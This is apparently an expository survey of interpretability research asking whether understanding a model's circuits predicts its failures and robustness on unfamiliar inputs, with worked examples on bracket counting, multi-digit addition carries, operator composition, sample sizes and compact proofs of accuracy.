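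A feature that affects the answer isn't necessarily a good predictor of correctness either. Some early activations had a strong effect on the answer but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly. In the digit exercise, copying the identity of a digit would change the answer, but a model that reads every digit correctly can still choose the wrong digit.

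The method also requires a good idea of the algorithm the model uses, and it worked best on tasks with clear steps. For the exam questions, which range from algebra to law, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, and causal methods had no general advantage over the model's confidence.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found a smaller advantage when models judged whether programs were correct. After a change of language, a probe on causally chosen directions beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 AUROC for Qwen3-Coder, but no method was significantly ahead for gpt-oss. The probe's advantage came mainly from identifying problems on which Qwen3-Coder's judgements were unreliable. Predictions did not transfer reliably from one set of test problems to another.

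### Causes and correlates

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can be reliable signals of its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reaches a different conclusion, because its attention heads predicted use of the nesting rule even where ablation showed that their patterns worked against the rule. These bracket experiments contradict Huang and colleagues' claim if it means that nothing else can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They are compatible with the narrower claim that causal features predict a single model's mistakes more robustly than other features do.

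The two experiments ask different questions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Bracket and question experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What they predict | Whether one answer is right | Which rule a model follows |
| What varies | Inputs to one large model | Training runs of many small models |
| What they observe | Activations on the new input | Attention on familiar inputs only |
| What they need beforehand | A known algorithm | Other models with known OOD behaviour |

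A correlate is useful only while whatever links it to the outcome stays the same. In one large model, a probe might learn that wrong answers tend to come with unusual wording. Rewording the prompts breaks this link, but the link between a stored position and the name the model outputs is part of the computation. Causal features therefore have an advantage when the inputs change.

In the bracket experiments, the link is a correlation across training runs, where whatever leads a model to learn the nesting rule also tends to give it a certain kind of head. Testing on OOD strings doesn't break this link, because the researchers have already measured the heads on familiar strings and the model's weights don't change. Changing how the models are trained can break it. The heads were less predictive for models with new combinations of settings, so this correlate also became less reliable outside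 the group of models in which the researchers had found it.

Neither experiment compares the two kinds of evidence fairly on both questions. Huang and colleagues did not try to predict which of many models would generalise. The bracket team did not check, for each string, whether a model had computed the number of open brackets and used it to answer. That check might have predicted individual mistakes better than the heads could, especially in the many models that followed the nesting rule only approximately.

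The choice also depends on what a researcher has available. Someone with one large model usually can't train hundreds of similar ones to find out which internal patterns accompany which rules. Counterfactual simulation requires no other models, but it requires the unfamiliar input.

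## Has reading a circuit revealed failures before they were tested?

A researcher who understood a model's circuit well enough could predict which inputs should break the model before running it on unfamiliar inputs, and without training many similar models. They could then write such an input and test it. With parity, researchers first saw models fail on skewed strings, then guessed that the models count. Published cases of predicting a failure from a circuit are rare, and the clearest involves a circuit for closing lists in Python code.

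### Counting brackets by averaging

Python puts lists between square brackets, and a list can contain other lists. After "values = [5, 3", a model that is finishing the list has to close one bracket. After "values = [ [5, 3", it has to close two. One of the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained does this in three steps:

1. The embedding marks every opening bracket. A head in layer 2 uses the mark as its value, so in effect an opening bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0.
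2. The head's queries are almost zero, which gives every position the same score. The head therefore attends to all positions equally, and its output is the average of the marks.
3. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no signal. Its softmax includes a sink, a constant that can absorb attention without adding anything to the output. If the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink. If it is high, the head writes a signal that makes the model close two brackets.

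Gao and colleagues call the average the nesting depth, but the true depth doesn't depend on how long the text is. The circuit instead computes

average = opening brackets so far / tokens so far,

which is a good guide to depth only when the text has a typical length and no other brackets. Some made-up numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose the second head's threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit treats list as |
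|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the model. To make the model add a stray closing bracket, they put the comment "# Don't get distracted: [" on the line above a flat list. Python ignores comments, so the right answer was still one closing bracket, but the model wrote two.

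For the other mistake, they lengthened a nested list to up to about 70 elements. As the list grew, the model became less likely to close both brackets, and on long lists it closed only one. The averaging head's output also shrank as the list grew, as the formula implies. The errors and the shrinking output together are better evidence for the explanation than the errors alone, because long inputs can break a model in many ways, most of which wouldn't involve this signal.

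The description of the circuit is simplified. Gao and colleagues removed an attention layer that amplifies the average between the two heads, and rescaled the first head's output to compensate. To check this, they replaced the layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of the first head's contribution. This harmed the model's general predictions only about a sixth as much as deleting the layer's contribution did. They found the long-list failure in the complete model, so the simplification can't have caused it.

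The long-list failure also appeared in ordinary transformers of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that it isn't peculiar to sparse models. The shared failure is weaker evidence that the ordinary models also average brackets, because other mechanisms, such as the head that finds the largest digit, also get worse as inputs get longer.

The explanation implies further failures. With the same made-up numbers, the average would be 0.2 for a flat list only five tokens into the text, so the model would mistake it for a nested one. The circuit as described has no part that subtracts closing brackets, so an earlier list should raise the average even if it was closed. Gao and colleagues describe the distraction only for unmatched brackets. If a closed list turned out not to distract the model, the explanation would be incomplete.

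### Carries that travel too far

A well-known hard case in addition is a carry that passes through several digits. In 445 + 555, the units produce a carry that raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the carry from the tens raises the hundreds from 9 to 10. The first digit of the answer, 1, therefore depends on the last digits of the two numbers, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to write that digit first.

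Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. They found that it works out each digit of the answer almost separately. For the thousands digit, the heads do the following:

- One head reads the two thousands digits and adds them, ignoring carries.
- Another reads the hundreds digits and determines whether they add up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9.
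- The third reads the tens digits and determines only whether they add up to 10 or more.

The MLP then combines the results, which have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP stores the right digit for each, but they did not test this. Ablation results support the first head's role. On sums without carries, ablating it raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

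The circuit can handle a carry that passes one pair of digits adding up to 9, as in 45 + 55, but not two. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so neither makes a carry by itself. The carry comes from the units, which the circuit doesn't use for the thousands digit. Following the researchers' pseudocode by hand gives 0000 instead of 1000.

Quirke and Barez analyzed addition itself before they analyzed the trained model. They listed the steps that any method of addition needs, sorted the training examples by the steps they required, and saw that the loss stayed high on long carries. They say that their analysis predicted this failure and that experiments confirmed it. But the failure was already visible in the training loss when they explained it in terms of the heads, so this is a weaker case of prediction than the bracket circuit.

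Long carries are rare in random sums. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to exactly 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. The chance that a carry starts at a given place and then has to pass k pairs that add up to 9 is therefore at least

0.45 × 0.1ᵏ,

where "at least" allows for the carry going further still.

| Pairs the carry must pass | Example | Chance at a given place | One-layer circuit |
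|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 + 55 | 1 in 22 | Right |
| 2 | 445 + 555 | 1 in 222 | Wrong |
| 3 | 4445 + 5555 | 1 in 2,222 | Wrong |

The pseudocode also implies an overall error rate. In a five-digit sum, a carry that has to pass two pairs can start at the units, the tens or the hundreds. No two of these can happen in the same sum, so the circuit should get 3 × 0.0045 = 1.35 per cent of random sums wrong. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that a one-layer model of this kind made 12,621 mistakes on a million questions, or 1.26 per cent. If the questions were random, this roughly matches the prediction, but it doesn't prove that the model failed on the predicted sums.

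Comparing the wrong answers digit by digit would be a stricter test. For 555 + 446, the pseudocode gives 0001, but Quirke and colleagues give the one-layer model's answer as 0901, as we would expect from a circuit that can't carry past even one 9. Both descriptions correctly imply that the model gets this sum wrong. However, a circuit that can't carry past a 9 would get about 17 per cent of random sums wrong, so the error count fits the pseudocode much better than this example does.

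A model with this circuit would score almost 99 per cent on an in-distribution test and zero on an out-of-distribution test with only longer carries.

### A circuit for longer carries

Quirke and colleagues first tried to fix the one-layer model without adding a layer. Training it on more sums with long carries made it learn faster but didn't lower its final loss. Giving it four or five heads didn't help, and neither did extra tokens between the question and the answer. The smallest model that worked had two layers with three heads each, as two heads per layer weren't enough. The researchers also altered 60 per cent of the training questions to include more hard cases, for example by changing digits so that more pairs added to 9.

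The new models use a method that works for a carry of any length. It puts each pair of digits into one of three classes: a carry if they add up to 10 or more, no carry if they add up to 8 or less, and uncertain if they add up to 9. To combine two neighbouring pairs, it keeps the left pair's class unless that is uncertain, in which case it takes the right pair's. In 555 + 448, for example:

| Pair | Sum | Class | Combined with the pairs to its left |
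|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 9 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Tens | 9 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Units | 13 | Carry | Carry |

The hundreds therefore pass on a carry, and the answer begins with 1. This resembles the pairing method for parity, except that a stretch of digits can set the carry, clear it or leave it unchanged.

Two-layer models trained this way made no mistakes in a million five-digit sums. Models for longer numbers made at most three mistakes per million sums up to 13 digits, 199 at 14 digits and 10 at 15. Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models across addition and subtraction, and found the same basic circuit in all 27 accurate models that could add. The models differed in which heads did which job and how many spare heads they had.

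The researchers tested the circuit's role more thoroughly in four of the models. Changing only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit and no others. In a five-digit model, they also kept the 48 parts they had identified, out of 152, and replaced each of the others with its average activation. The model retained 94 per cent of its accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random parts instead.

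This fix doesn't test whether the circuit generalises out of distribution, because the extra training questions put long carries in the training distribution. Testing a million random sums can't show that the model handles the longest carries either, because a carry from the units has to pass all 12 other digit pairs in fewer than one in a trillion 13-digit sums. Quirke and colleagues report that most of their models can solve sums such as 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, where the carry passes eight pairs. For carries longer than those tested, the main evidence that the model will succeed is its circuit.

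### Misleading a larger model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns to mislead Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. When a text has lines of limited width, the model has to predict where each line ends. It counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and starts a new line if the next word won't fit. Some of the counting heads find where the current line began by attending to the previous line break.

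Some of these heads behave differently in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, some attended to the symbol "@@" instead of the previous line break. This symbol separates parts of a diff, so it can be a sensible place to start counting. The heads might treat it the same way in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into a passage about chemical elements without changing the length of the lines. The model had originally predicted a line break with probability 0.79, which was correct because the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit on the line. After the insertion, it no longer predicted the line break. As the researchers had expected, the attention heads attended to "@@" as well as the previous line break. The symbol also misled the model when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

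Any odd pair of characters might disrupt a prediction, so the researchers tried 180 other pairs in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used as separators. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more.

This extends the approach to a much larger model, but the reasoning differs from the bracket case. Gao and colleagues worked out from the averaging step which inputs would cause failures. Gurnee and colleagues first had to see the heads behave differently in real diffs, then guessed that the same behaviour would occur in places where it did harm. Someone who had studied the heads only in ordinary prose would have had no reason to try "@@".

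### How much do these cases prove?

These predictions are more specific than a forecast that a model will do badly on unfamiliar data. The bracket explanation implies that a stray bracket will make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one, and that extra length will make it mistake a nested list for a flat one. It also identifies the internal signal that should change. A vague or mistaken explanation would be unlikely to get all of this right.

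But there are very few cases, and the researchers chose them. Gao and colleagues set up 20 tasks and interpreted circuits for three, which they picked because the circuits looked simple. They describe deliberate attacks only on the bracket circuit. None of these papers reports how many predicted failures its researchers didn't find. The bracket team calculated precision and recall for its forecasts from attention heads, but no one can do the same for failures predicted from circuits without a record of unsuccessful attempts.

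It is also unclear how much the circuits helped. Testers routinely try longer inputs, and anyone who can add by hand might think of testing long carries. A stray bracket in a comment is less obvious, but a careful tester might still try it. "@@" is the hardest to guess, although a few of the 180 other pairs also did serious damage, so a large enough random search would probably have found something similar. To measure how much a circuit helps, researchers would have to compare testers who can see it with testers who can't but have the same amount of time.

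Predicting failures is also easier than predicting successes. If a circuit controls the answer and gets an input wrong, the model will get it wrong unless another part compensates. A partial explanation can be enough to find such an input. This fits OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which presents the work of Gao and colleagues and describes relatively simple partial explanations as predictive of behaviour, though much of the models' computation remains uninterpreted. To predict a success, a researcher also has to rule out interference from the rest of the model, so proofs of performance have to account for the whole model.

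### Easy to read and easy to break

The simplified bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Gao and colleagues understood it well enough to predict what it would do on new inputs, so it is legible in the sense used here. It is also brittle, because one stray bracket or a long list can make it fail.

The circuit is therefore a counterexample to the claim that legible circuits are always robust, but it doesn't show whether they are more robust on average. The one relevant comparison shows no sign of an advantage, since long lists also caused errors in the ordinary models, whose circuits are typically much larger. Gao and colleagues don't report that either kind of model handled longer lists than the other.

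The addition models are evidence against the legibility claim. The one-layer model, which fails on long carries, used 15 heads and 6 MLPs, counting each one separately at every position where it matters. By the same count, the two-layer models that solved five-digit sums without a mistake used 22 or 30 heads and 15 or 16 MLPs. The general method is easy to state, but its circuit is larger and took more work to trace than the one-layer model's.

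## What would show that the mechanism explains robustness?

Quirke and colleagues' two-layer models learned to handle long carries after training on extra questions that contained them. Someone who knew about those questions could have expected the improvement without examining the models' attention heads. This suggests a rival to the robustness hypothesis, in which the training data determine both a model's mechanism and its robustness. If so, the two will be correlated, but a researcher who knows the data will learn nothing more about robustness by looking inside the model.

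### How much do the training data decide?

Some of the best evidence for the rival explanation comes from models that turn statements into questions. The training questions have to fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, so Qin and colleagues varied a second task in the training data, in which the model repeats a statement. In some of these statements, a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" (centre embedding). In the others, the extra clause comes at the end.

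The researchers trained models from 50 random seeds on each dataset, and every model had perfect in-distribution accuracy. None of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule when the dataset had no centre-embedded statements to repeat. The models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the repeated statements were centre-embedded. The number of statements of each type in the training data therefore predicts which rule a model will learn for questions.

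Variety mattered too. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same grammatical structure. Qin and colleagues varied the number of structures among the centre-embedded statements while keeping the amount of data the same:

| Different structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen |
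| 5 to 20 | OOD accuracy swung up and down during training |
| 50 or more | Models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule |

However, when about 10 per cent of the repeated statements had their extra clause at the end, some of the models with stable OOD scores always followed the hierarchical rule and others always followed the linear one. These models had the same training data and differed only in their random seeds, so no statistic of the data could predict which rule a given model would follow.

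Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, measured how much depends on exactly what the training data leave out. The model receives five numbers from 0 to 63, which we can call a, b, c, d and u. Two hidden operators connect the first four:

(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d.

The model has to identify the operators and then apply them to a, b and u. The seven possible operators work on the numbers' binary digits. Given 12, 9, 1, 5 and 8, for example, the only pair that fits is XOR followed by OR, because 12 XOR 9 is 5 and 5 OR 1 is 5. The model should then compute 5 OR 8, which is 13.

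Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. Gray held out each pair in turn and trained three small transformers on the other 48. Accuracy on the familiar pairs was always between 88 and 94 per cent, but average accuracy on the held-out pair ranged from 9.2 to 73.2 per cent, depending on the pair.

Gray attributes the differences between operator pairs to how tightly the visible examples constrain each pair. XOR followed by OR was the easiest of the four pairs studied in detail, because many training examples help determine how these operators behave. A right shift followed by XOR reached only 28.2 per cent. A right shift drops the last binary digit, so different numbers can give the same result, and a model with a slightly wrong version of the operator can still fit the training examples.

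This dependence can be sharp. In a related experiment, Gray trained models to predict how a row of cells changes over time under a rule with 32 entries. Some entries were hidden from training, so the only evidence about them was that a wrong value would spoil later predictions. All ten models recovered the hidden entries when there were 14, with an average accuracy of 99.8 per cent, but none did when there were 16.

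Two results from the operator experiment are nevertheless evidence against the idea that the training data alone determine accuracy on held-out pairs. First, Gray wrote a program that estimated each operator from the training examples and then tried every pair. It scored at least 99.2 per cent on all seven held-out pairs for which Gray lists results, including two on which the transformers scored about 12 per cent. The training data therefore contained the information needed for those pairs, but the transformers did not learn it. Second, the three models trained with different seeds scored 37.0, 47.6 and 78.6 per cent on NAND followed by OR.

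Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, identified two properties of the data that predict OOD accuracy across many ways of dividing the same task. Their models take a string of letters and apply a sequence of functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. The OOD test uses familiar functions in new sequences. Direct models give only the final answer, while step-by-step models also write out each intermediate result.

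The first property is whether a new sequence of functions gives the same output as one in training. Sorting a string and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting, so a model trained on one order can pass a test on the other without having learned to combine functions. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1 per cent of strings. By that measure, direct models scored 4 per cent when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70 per cent when all of them did. When equivalence required 95 per cent agreement instead, the score on test sequences with no equivalent was 84 per cent, because many partial overlaps no longer counted.

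The second property, module coverage, is how well the training sequences cover the positions in which each function appears in the test. If p(j) is the mix of functions at position j in training, q(j) is the mix in the test, and a sequence has k positions, the mismatch is

D = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(q(j) ‖ p(j)).

KL divergence is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ more. Accuracy fell steadily as D increased, in both direct and step-by-step models. A researcher could compute D from two lists of sequences before training any model.

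In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trace a model's weaknesses to the order in which it learns skills, while deliberately treating the model as a black box. When people add four numbers, they start with the units and carry to the left. But the transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first.

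The statistics of the training data can explain this order. The hundreds digit of one number gives some information about the thousands digit of the total. Its units digit gives none about the total's units digit unless the model also knows something about the carry, because the other three numbers can make the total end in any digit. For example, if one number ends in 9 and the units add up to less than 10, the total must end in 9. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed close to chance even after hundreds of thousands of training steps.

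Zhao and colleagues' models for sorting numbers learned several skills in parallel, and these skills could interfere with one another. The final error rate on ordinary test lists was 1.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues then tried lists that contained pairs such as 6589 and 6682, where the smaller number has the smaller second digit but the larger last digit. On 6.63 per cent of these lists, the model mixed up the digits of different numbers, for example by writing 6582 and 6689. The rate was 3.61 per cent when the smaller number also had the smaller last digit. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness without examining any circuits, so their results can't show whether a circuit would have predicted the errors more precisely.

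These studies refute the extreme version of the rival explanation, that training data alone determine robustness, because models trained on the same data can behave very differently. Architecture also matters, since training on extra examples with long carries did not fix the one-layer addition model. The studies do not rule out a weaker version, in which the data explain most of the differences between models trained on different datasets, and the models' internals explain only the differences between seeds.

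This weaker version is compatible with the robustness hypothesis, because data can affect a trained model's behaviour only by changing its weights. The data may produce a general mechanism that makes the model robust. But comparing datasets can't show that the mechanism causes the robustness. When He and colleagues added two-hop questions that used isolated facts, for instance, they changed the data and the model's internals together. To separate the two, researchers need models trained on the same data that have different mechanisms.

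### What a confirming study needs

Such a study needs many models that have nearly the same ID accuracy but behave differently out of distribution. If ID accuracy varied as well, the robust models might simply have learned more overall. Researchers should also examine the mechanism and run the OOD test on the same saved weights. When the OOD score keeps swinging during training, as it did in some of Qin and colleagues' runs, a circuit found at one point may not predict the model's behaviour at another very well.

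The researchers then have to measure the mechanism on ID data, using criteria they fixed before seeing any OOD results. Otherwise they may mistake a chance correlation for a real one. For example, a six-layer model with eight heads per layer has 48 heads. If none were related to robustness and the researchers tested each at the 5 per cent significance level, they should still expect 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 heads to look significant.

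Forecasts based on circuits should be compared with forecasts that take less work. In the bracket experiments, training settings alone predicted the rule better than attention heads did, as long as the settings were familiar. Forecasts can also use data statistics such as D, or simple measures of behaviour such as a model's loss on ID data or its accuracy on unusual ID examples. If accuracy on lists with misleading last digits predicted OOD accuracy as well as a circuit did, a researcher who only wanted a forecast would not need to find the circuit, though it might still explain the model's behaviour.

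Some of the test models should come from training settings and data mixtures that weren't used to build the forecast. If two-layer models with strong weight decay usually follow the nested rule and also tend to have a certain kind of head, the head could predict the rule only because it correlates with those training settings. Holding out whole settings removes this problem, but holding out individual models doesn't, because other models with the same settings remain in the data used to build the forecast.

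One kind of out-of-distribution test isn't enough. A model with a good circuit for nesting and a poor encoding of position should do well on improperly ordered brackets and badly on very long strings, and a researcher who understands the mechanism should be able to predict both results. If an internal pattern predicted success equally well on every shift, including those the mechanism can't help with, it might only be a sign of a generally better-trained model. Pruthi and colleagues' results show that a test input also has to require the mechanism, because a new sequence of functions can have a familiar overall effect.

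The last requirement is an intervention that changes the mechanism but not the data, because a correlation between the mechanism and robustness could come from a common cause. Gray provides a small example. In a model trained without XOR followed by OR, ablating one attention head reduced accuracy on that pair from 69 to 47 per cent but reduced accuracy on familiar pairs by only 1.7 percentage points. However, this result comes from one head in one model, and an unfamiliar pair may be easier to disrupt in general. A stronger experiment would also ablate other heads whose removal lowers accuracy on familiar pairs by the same amount, and check that it lowers accuracy on the new pair by less.

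Researchers can also intervene during training, as Li, Guo and Andreas did when they used an extra training signal to steer models towards one permutation-tracking algorithm. To test the causal claim this way, researchers would have to show that the signal affects robustness by changing which algorithm the model learns, because one of Li, Guo and Andreas's signals helped without changing the type of algorithm.

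### How many models are enough?

Suppose a study finds that a circuit measure predicts robustness with an AUROC of 0.75. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives the approximate standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If A is the AUROC and the study has n₁ robust models and n₂ brittle ones, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂),

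where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates how often two random robust models both rank above a random brittle one, and Q₂ how often one robust model ranks above two brittle ones. With A = 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. For 50 models of each kind,

SE² = (0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804) / 2,500 ≈ 0.0024,

so the standard error is about 0.05. The 95 per cent range extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate:

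| Robust models | Brittle models | Standard error | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

Ten models of each kind are too few to tell whether the circuit measure is nearly useless or nearly perfect. For the 79 question-forming models, of which about 53 followed the hierarchical rule, the reported AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.05, which gives a range of roughly 0.65 to 0.87. The whole range is above chance, but how well the measure predicts remains quite uncertain.

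Showing that circuits beat a predictor that takes less compute requires more models than showing that they beat chance. Suppose the circuit measure scores 0.75 and a data statistic scores 0.65, with 50 robust and 50 brittle models. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.07, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. It would take nearly 110 models of each kind for the gap to reach two standard errors. Testing both predictors on the same models usually reduces the number needed, because their errors tend to be similar.

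The formula also assumes that the models are independent. The bracket forecast covered 180 models but only 12 combinations of settings, with 15 models in each. For a claim about new settings, 12 is closer to the real sample size than 180.

### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The predictive, causal and legibility claims could each fail separately:

| Claim | What would count against it |
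|---|---|
| Predictive | For models with new training settings, adding the mechanism to a forecast based on settings, data statistics and ID behaviour doesn't improve it |
| Causal | Damaging the mechanism leaves OOD accuracy unchanged and no backup circuit takes over, or giving brittle models the mechanism doesn't make them more robust |
| Legibility | Among models with equal ID accuracy, those with circuits that people can understand are no more robust than the rest |

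The studies would have to be large enough to detect a useful effect. An AUROC of 0.55 from 20 models refutes nothing.

A single model that has a general mechanism and still fails isn't decisive either, because one of its parts may be operating outside the range in which it works. Researchers have to state that range in advance, or they could explain away any failure this way. For example, the attention head that scores each digit at twice its value gives a single 7 more than half of the weight when there are seven 6s in the list, but less than half when there are eight. If the head copies whatever it attends to, the model should be right with seven 6s and wrong with eight. If the model were wrong with three, the length of the list couldn't explain the failure, and the researchers would have misunderstood the mechanism.

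### Proving accuracy from the weights

Even a large study only samples a model's behaviour. A proof from the weights can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has ever run. Gross and colleagues obtained their guarantees for the largest-of-four task by writing programs that take a model's weights and return a number b. A separate mathematical argument shows that, whatever the weights,

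b ≤ true accuracy.

A program that always returns zero satisfies this condition but is useless. Running the model on every list takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Someone who understands the mechanism can write much faster programs that still return a useful number.

The first way to reduce the number of cases the proof must check is to separate the model's output into what the head attends to, what it copies, and what the last number contributes directly. A number's position in the list has very little effect on any of these, so the proof can assume the worst possible order instead of checking every order.

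The next reduction in the number of cases is possible because an attention head takes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on certain simpler lists, it is also right on the original. For the list 3, 5, 9, 2, the simpler lists keep the largest number, 9, and the last number, 2, and contain at most one other value, as in 3, 3, 9, 2 and 5, 5, 9, 2. The output on the original list is in effect a blend of the outputs on these, so an answer that scores highest on all of them also scores highest on the original. The program now has to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three values instead of all 64⁴ lists.

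Shorter proofs avoid even the combinations of three. They use the finding that the head's scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number it is scoring. In the table of scores for every pair of numbers, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The proofs can therefore group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about what the head copies from them.

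| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two values | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof that checks three values is about four million times shorter than one that runs every list. The last two rows differ only in how they handle a sum of two uncertain quantities. The cruder version takes the worst case of each quantity separately, even when the two worst cases can't occur together. The better version first moves the predictable part of one quantity into the other, so less is left to bound by its worst case.

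These savings grow with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues also trained models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, and the three-value proof guaranteed average accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent. The proof took under two minutes, whereas running a model on every list of 20 numbers would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

A guarantee can cover an OOD test if the proof is about the OOD inputs. An average over all lists isn't enough, because a guarantee of 95.3 per cent allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, which could all fall in one unusual group of lists. Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other distributions, so a researcher could use it to prove a guarantee for that group specifically.

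A higher guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model. Using the same kind of proof, Gross and colleagues obtained higher guarantees for models whose attention scores came closer to the single pattern. But nearly all of these models had a true accuracy above 99 per cent, so the differences between their guarantees mostly reflect how well the explanation fits each model.

### Why the guarantees weaken

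The part of a model that an explanation leaves out may look like random noise. Random errors largely cancel. If 100 of them each raise or lower a score by 0.1, their total is typically about 1. Unless a proof shows why the errors cancel, it has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

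Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations in many layers using one shared set of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, the proof uses

εₗ ≤ Kεₗ₋₁ + δ,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and δ is the new error from describing that layer. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. The paper reports useful bounds within a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, but none for the model as a whole.

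Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at the same time. Adding a penalty during crosscoder training reduced this interaction. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron, the description retained about 60 per cent of the MLP's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

Proofs have been more successful at exposing incomplete explanations of small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. Wu and colleagues turned two earlier teams' differing accounts of how such networks work into proofs, but neither proof gave a useful guarantee. A proof based on their own account, which combines elements of both, guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks and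 took a third as long as checking every pair. For the other 55 per cent, either the explanation was incomplete or the proof's lower bound on accuracy was too low.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a similar gap in the standard account of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output has the right form for adding angles, but not how its neurons produce it. An explanation with such a gap can pass ablation tests, but a proof based on it has to check the MLP's behaviour case by case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation, by how short the proof is and how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy.

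Other recent guarantees cover a region around familiar inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, hold under every small change to one input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both this kind of verification and compact proofs still work only on small models. These regional guarantees also have limited value for out-of-distribution tests, because a list twice as long or a string with deeper nesting is usually well outside the region.
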